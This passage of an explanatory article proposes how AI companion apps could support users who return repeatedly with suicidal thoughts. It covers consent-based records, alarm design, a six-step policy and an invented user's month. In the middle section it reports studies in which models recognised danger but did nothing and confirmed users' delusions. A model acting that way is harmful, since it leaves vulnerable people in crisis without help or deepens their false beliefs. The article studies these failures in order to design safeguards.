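Pendse and colleagues point out that therapists usually explain the limits of confidentiality before a client reveals anything sensitive. Chatbot users rarely get such an explanation. The 988 Lifeline notes that US health privacy law often lets care providers share information without a patient's permission, but it still asks its centres to make every effort to get a person's consent before contacting their therapist.

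A companion could follow the same principle by keeping two kinds of record. The first would be a safety note with only the date and the user's answers about suicide. The company would tell all users that it keeps these notes and would delete each one after about a month. The second would hold the user's plan and history, and the companion would save it only if the user agreed. Users should be able to read, correct and delete this second record, and anyone who refuses it should get the same support.

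Whether a companion should keep even the short note without asking the user is debatable. Someone who shares a phone, or worries that a record could reach their employer, may say less. But without any record, a companion can't notice a change, and it is hard for people in crisis to weigh a privacy setting.

### When should an alarm go off?

An alarm that counts flags per user has the same flaw as the Australian helpline records, where people who called more often had more chances to be flagged.

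Suppose software wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations, and a reviewer looks at any account with three flags in 30 days. If neither user is in danger, someone who chats once every night has a 19% chance of setting off a false alarm in a month, compared with about 0.05% for someone who chats four times a month.

Even correct flags can fail to show reviewers which nights are worse than others. A user who has suicidal thoughts every night would set off this alarm on the third night and keep it on for the rest of the month.

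It would be better to have one alarm for present danger, however often the person has chatted, and another for a change from their own recent answers. A company should compare tonight's answers with those from the calmest week on record as well as last week's, because someone who gets slightly worse every week would never stand out against last week alone.

### A policy for users who return in crisis

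The helpline evidence supports a policy with six steps. None of them has evidence from real users of AI companions.

| Step | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly about suicidal thoughts and tonight's safety, every time | Recommended by practitioners | US helpline guidance, with some support from simulated chats |
| Acknowledge openly that the user has been here before | Recommended by practitioners | US helpline guidance |
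| Make a plan with the user and return to it | Recommended by practitioners, partly tested | Safety plans in clinical care, and small studies of planned calls |
| Pay attention to the person as well as the problem | Recommended by practitioners, partly tested | Studies of frequent callers, and a trial of counsellor training |
| Vary redirection and fit it to what the user has said | Inferred | Interviews with people who text crisis services |
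| Bring in a person at a stated threshold | Inferred | ChatGPT's human review, and the problem with counting flags |

988 Lifeline suggests asking, "Have you had any thoughts like that since we last talked?" This covers the first two steps, because it checks the risk and shows that the counsellor remembers. A companion should sound pleased that the person has come back, since the same guidance reminds counsellors that they want people to reach out whenever they are struggling, however often that is.

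The developer has to decide in advance what the companion will do after each answer, because models can recognise danger and do nothing about it. Aquilina and colleagues had four open models assess the user's distress before every reply. This nearly doubled the odds that a model would point the user to support. It also made harmful replies less likely, except with deluded users.

The models confirmed delusions significantly less often only when the researchers had them both check for delusions and write themselves a recommendation on how to respond. Even this approach depends on a reliable check, and one model missed 80% of the delusional messages.

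The plan should also guide when the companion gives advice. On a night when the user is stuck and nothing has changed, the companion can go back to a step that has helped before and leave new suggestions for later. When the user asks what to do next, it should move on from calming exercises. Moving on was another weak point in the simulations by Min and colleagues. Among users who were ready for longer-term help and had brought their crisis up again, 17% to 26% of the advice, depending on the type of crisis, still lagged behind what they were ready for.

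Paying attention to the person means asking about more than tonight's distress. If a user has mentioned dreading a hospital appointment, the companion should later ask how it went. This also gives the user something to talk about other than suicide, so they don't need a crisis to get the companion's attention.

A human reviewer should join the conversation if any of these is true:

- The user intends to act on suicidal thoughts or has made a plan.
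- The user can't say that they will be safe until tomorrow.
- The user's answers are clearly worse than usual for them.

The companion should explain these thresholds while the user is fairly calm. The drawback is that some people may then hide their thoughts to avoid a reviewer. But a stranger who joins without warning could destroy the user's trust just when they most need help.

### One user over 30 nights

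Nadia, an invented user, is 41, lives alone and is off work with a long illness. She sees a therapist every two weeks. She tells her companion about suicidal thoughts on 23 of 30 nights: 12 of the first 16, night 17, and 10 of the last 13.

On night 1, she says she sometimes wishes she were dead. The companion asks directly about suicide, and she says she has thoughts of it but no plan or intention to act on them. The companion shows her a crisis line and asks what made today so hard.

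On night 3, they write a plan, and she agrees to save it. It lists the signs of a bad evening, two things that have helped before, her sister's number and the crisis line. She also names a neighbour a reviewer may contact in an emergency. On night 5, the companion mentions that she has come back most evenings and asks whether a regular time would suit her. On night 8, it learns that her therapist doesn't know about the suicidal thoughts, and it offers to help her write a message. She declines, so it waits until the evening before her next appointment to ask again.

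Most of these nights are alike. Nadia gives the same answers about suicide, and no alarm goes off.

On night 17, Nadia writes that it's the same as always. The companion asks anyway, and this time she says that she has decided when she would do it and that her sister has gone abroad for a month. That meets the first threshold. The companion tells her that tonight sounds different and that a reviewer is joining, as they had agreed. It asks whether she can stay safe for the next hour, offers her two sentences to read to the crisis line, and keeps talking to her until a counsellor answers. The reviewer rings the neighbour. If Nadia couldn't stay safe, the next call would be to emergency services.

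She doesn't open the app on night 19. She could be better or much worse, so the reviewer asks the neighbour to knock. On night 21, she sends her therapist the message. By night 30, she still has suicidal thoughts some evenings, but her therapist knows about them and the plan lists a second person to ring.

Here is how three simpler policies would have treated her.

| Policy | Nights 1 to 16 | Night 17 |
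|---|---|---|
| The same hotline message each night | She sees it 12 times | She sees it again, and nothing marks the change |
| A cap of 12 chats a month | She talks as usual | The app is closed to her |
| Open-ended comfort with no plan | She feels heard | The companion may comfort her without asking what has changed |

Companion apps in the tests by Liao and colleagues rarely referred anyone to crisis help, so even a fixed hotline message would improve them. But it fails Nadia because she gets the same message on a dangerous night as on an ordinary one, and by night 17 she may have stopped reading it.

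The monthly cap is likely to cut people off in their worst months, because that is probably when they use a companion most. A cap of 30 minutes a night would let Nadia open the app on night 17 and might protect her sleep, but it would cut her off if she needed 40 minutes to admit what had changed.

On an ordinary night, open-ended comfort is the hardest approach to fault, and Nadia might well prefer it. But her therapist would probably still not know by night 17, no one would have the neighbour's number, and the companion might take "the same as always" at face value. After 12 nights of agreeing that nothing helps, the companion would also be in a poor position to suggest a phone call.

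The six-step policy can fail too. It depends on Nadia answering honestly, on an accurate memory and on a reviewer who is free within minutes. A company with thousands of such users may struggle to provide that reviewer. The policy may also make her more dependent, because a companion that knows her plan, her sister and her bad evenings is harder to give up than one that only gives her a phone number. With users' permission, a company could check for this by tracking whether their contact with the people in their plans increases over time, or only their contact with the companion.
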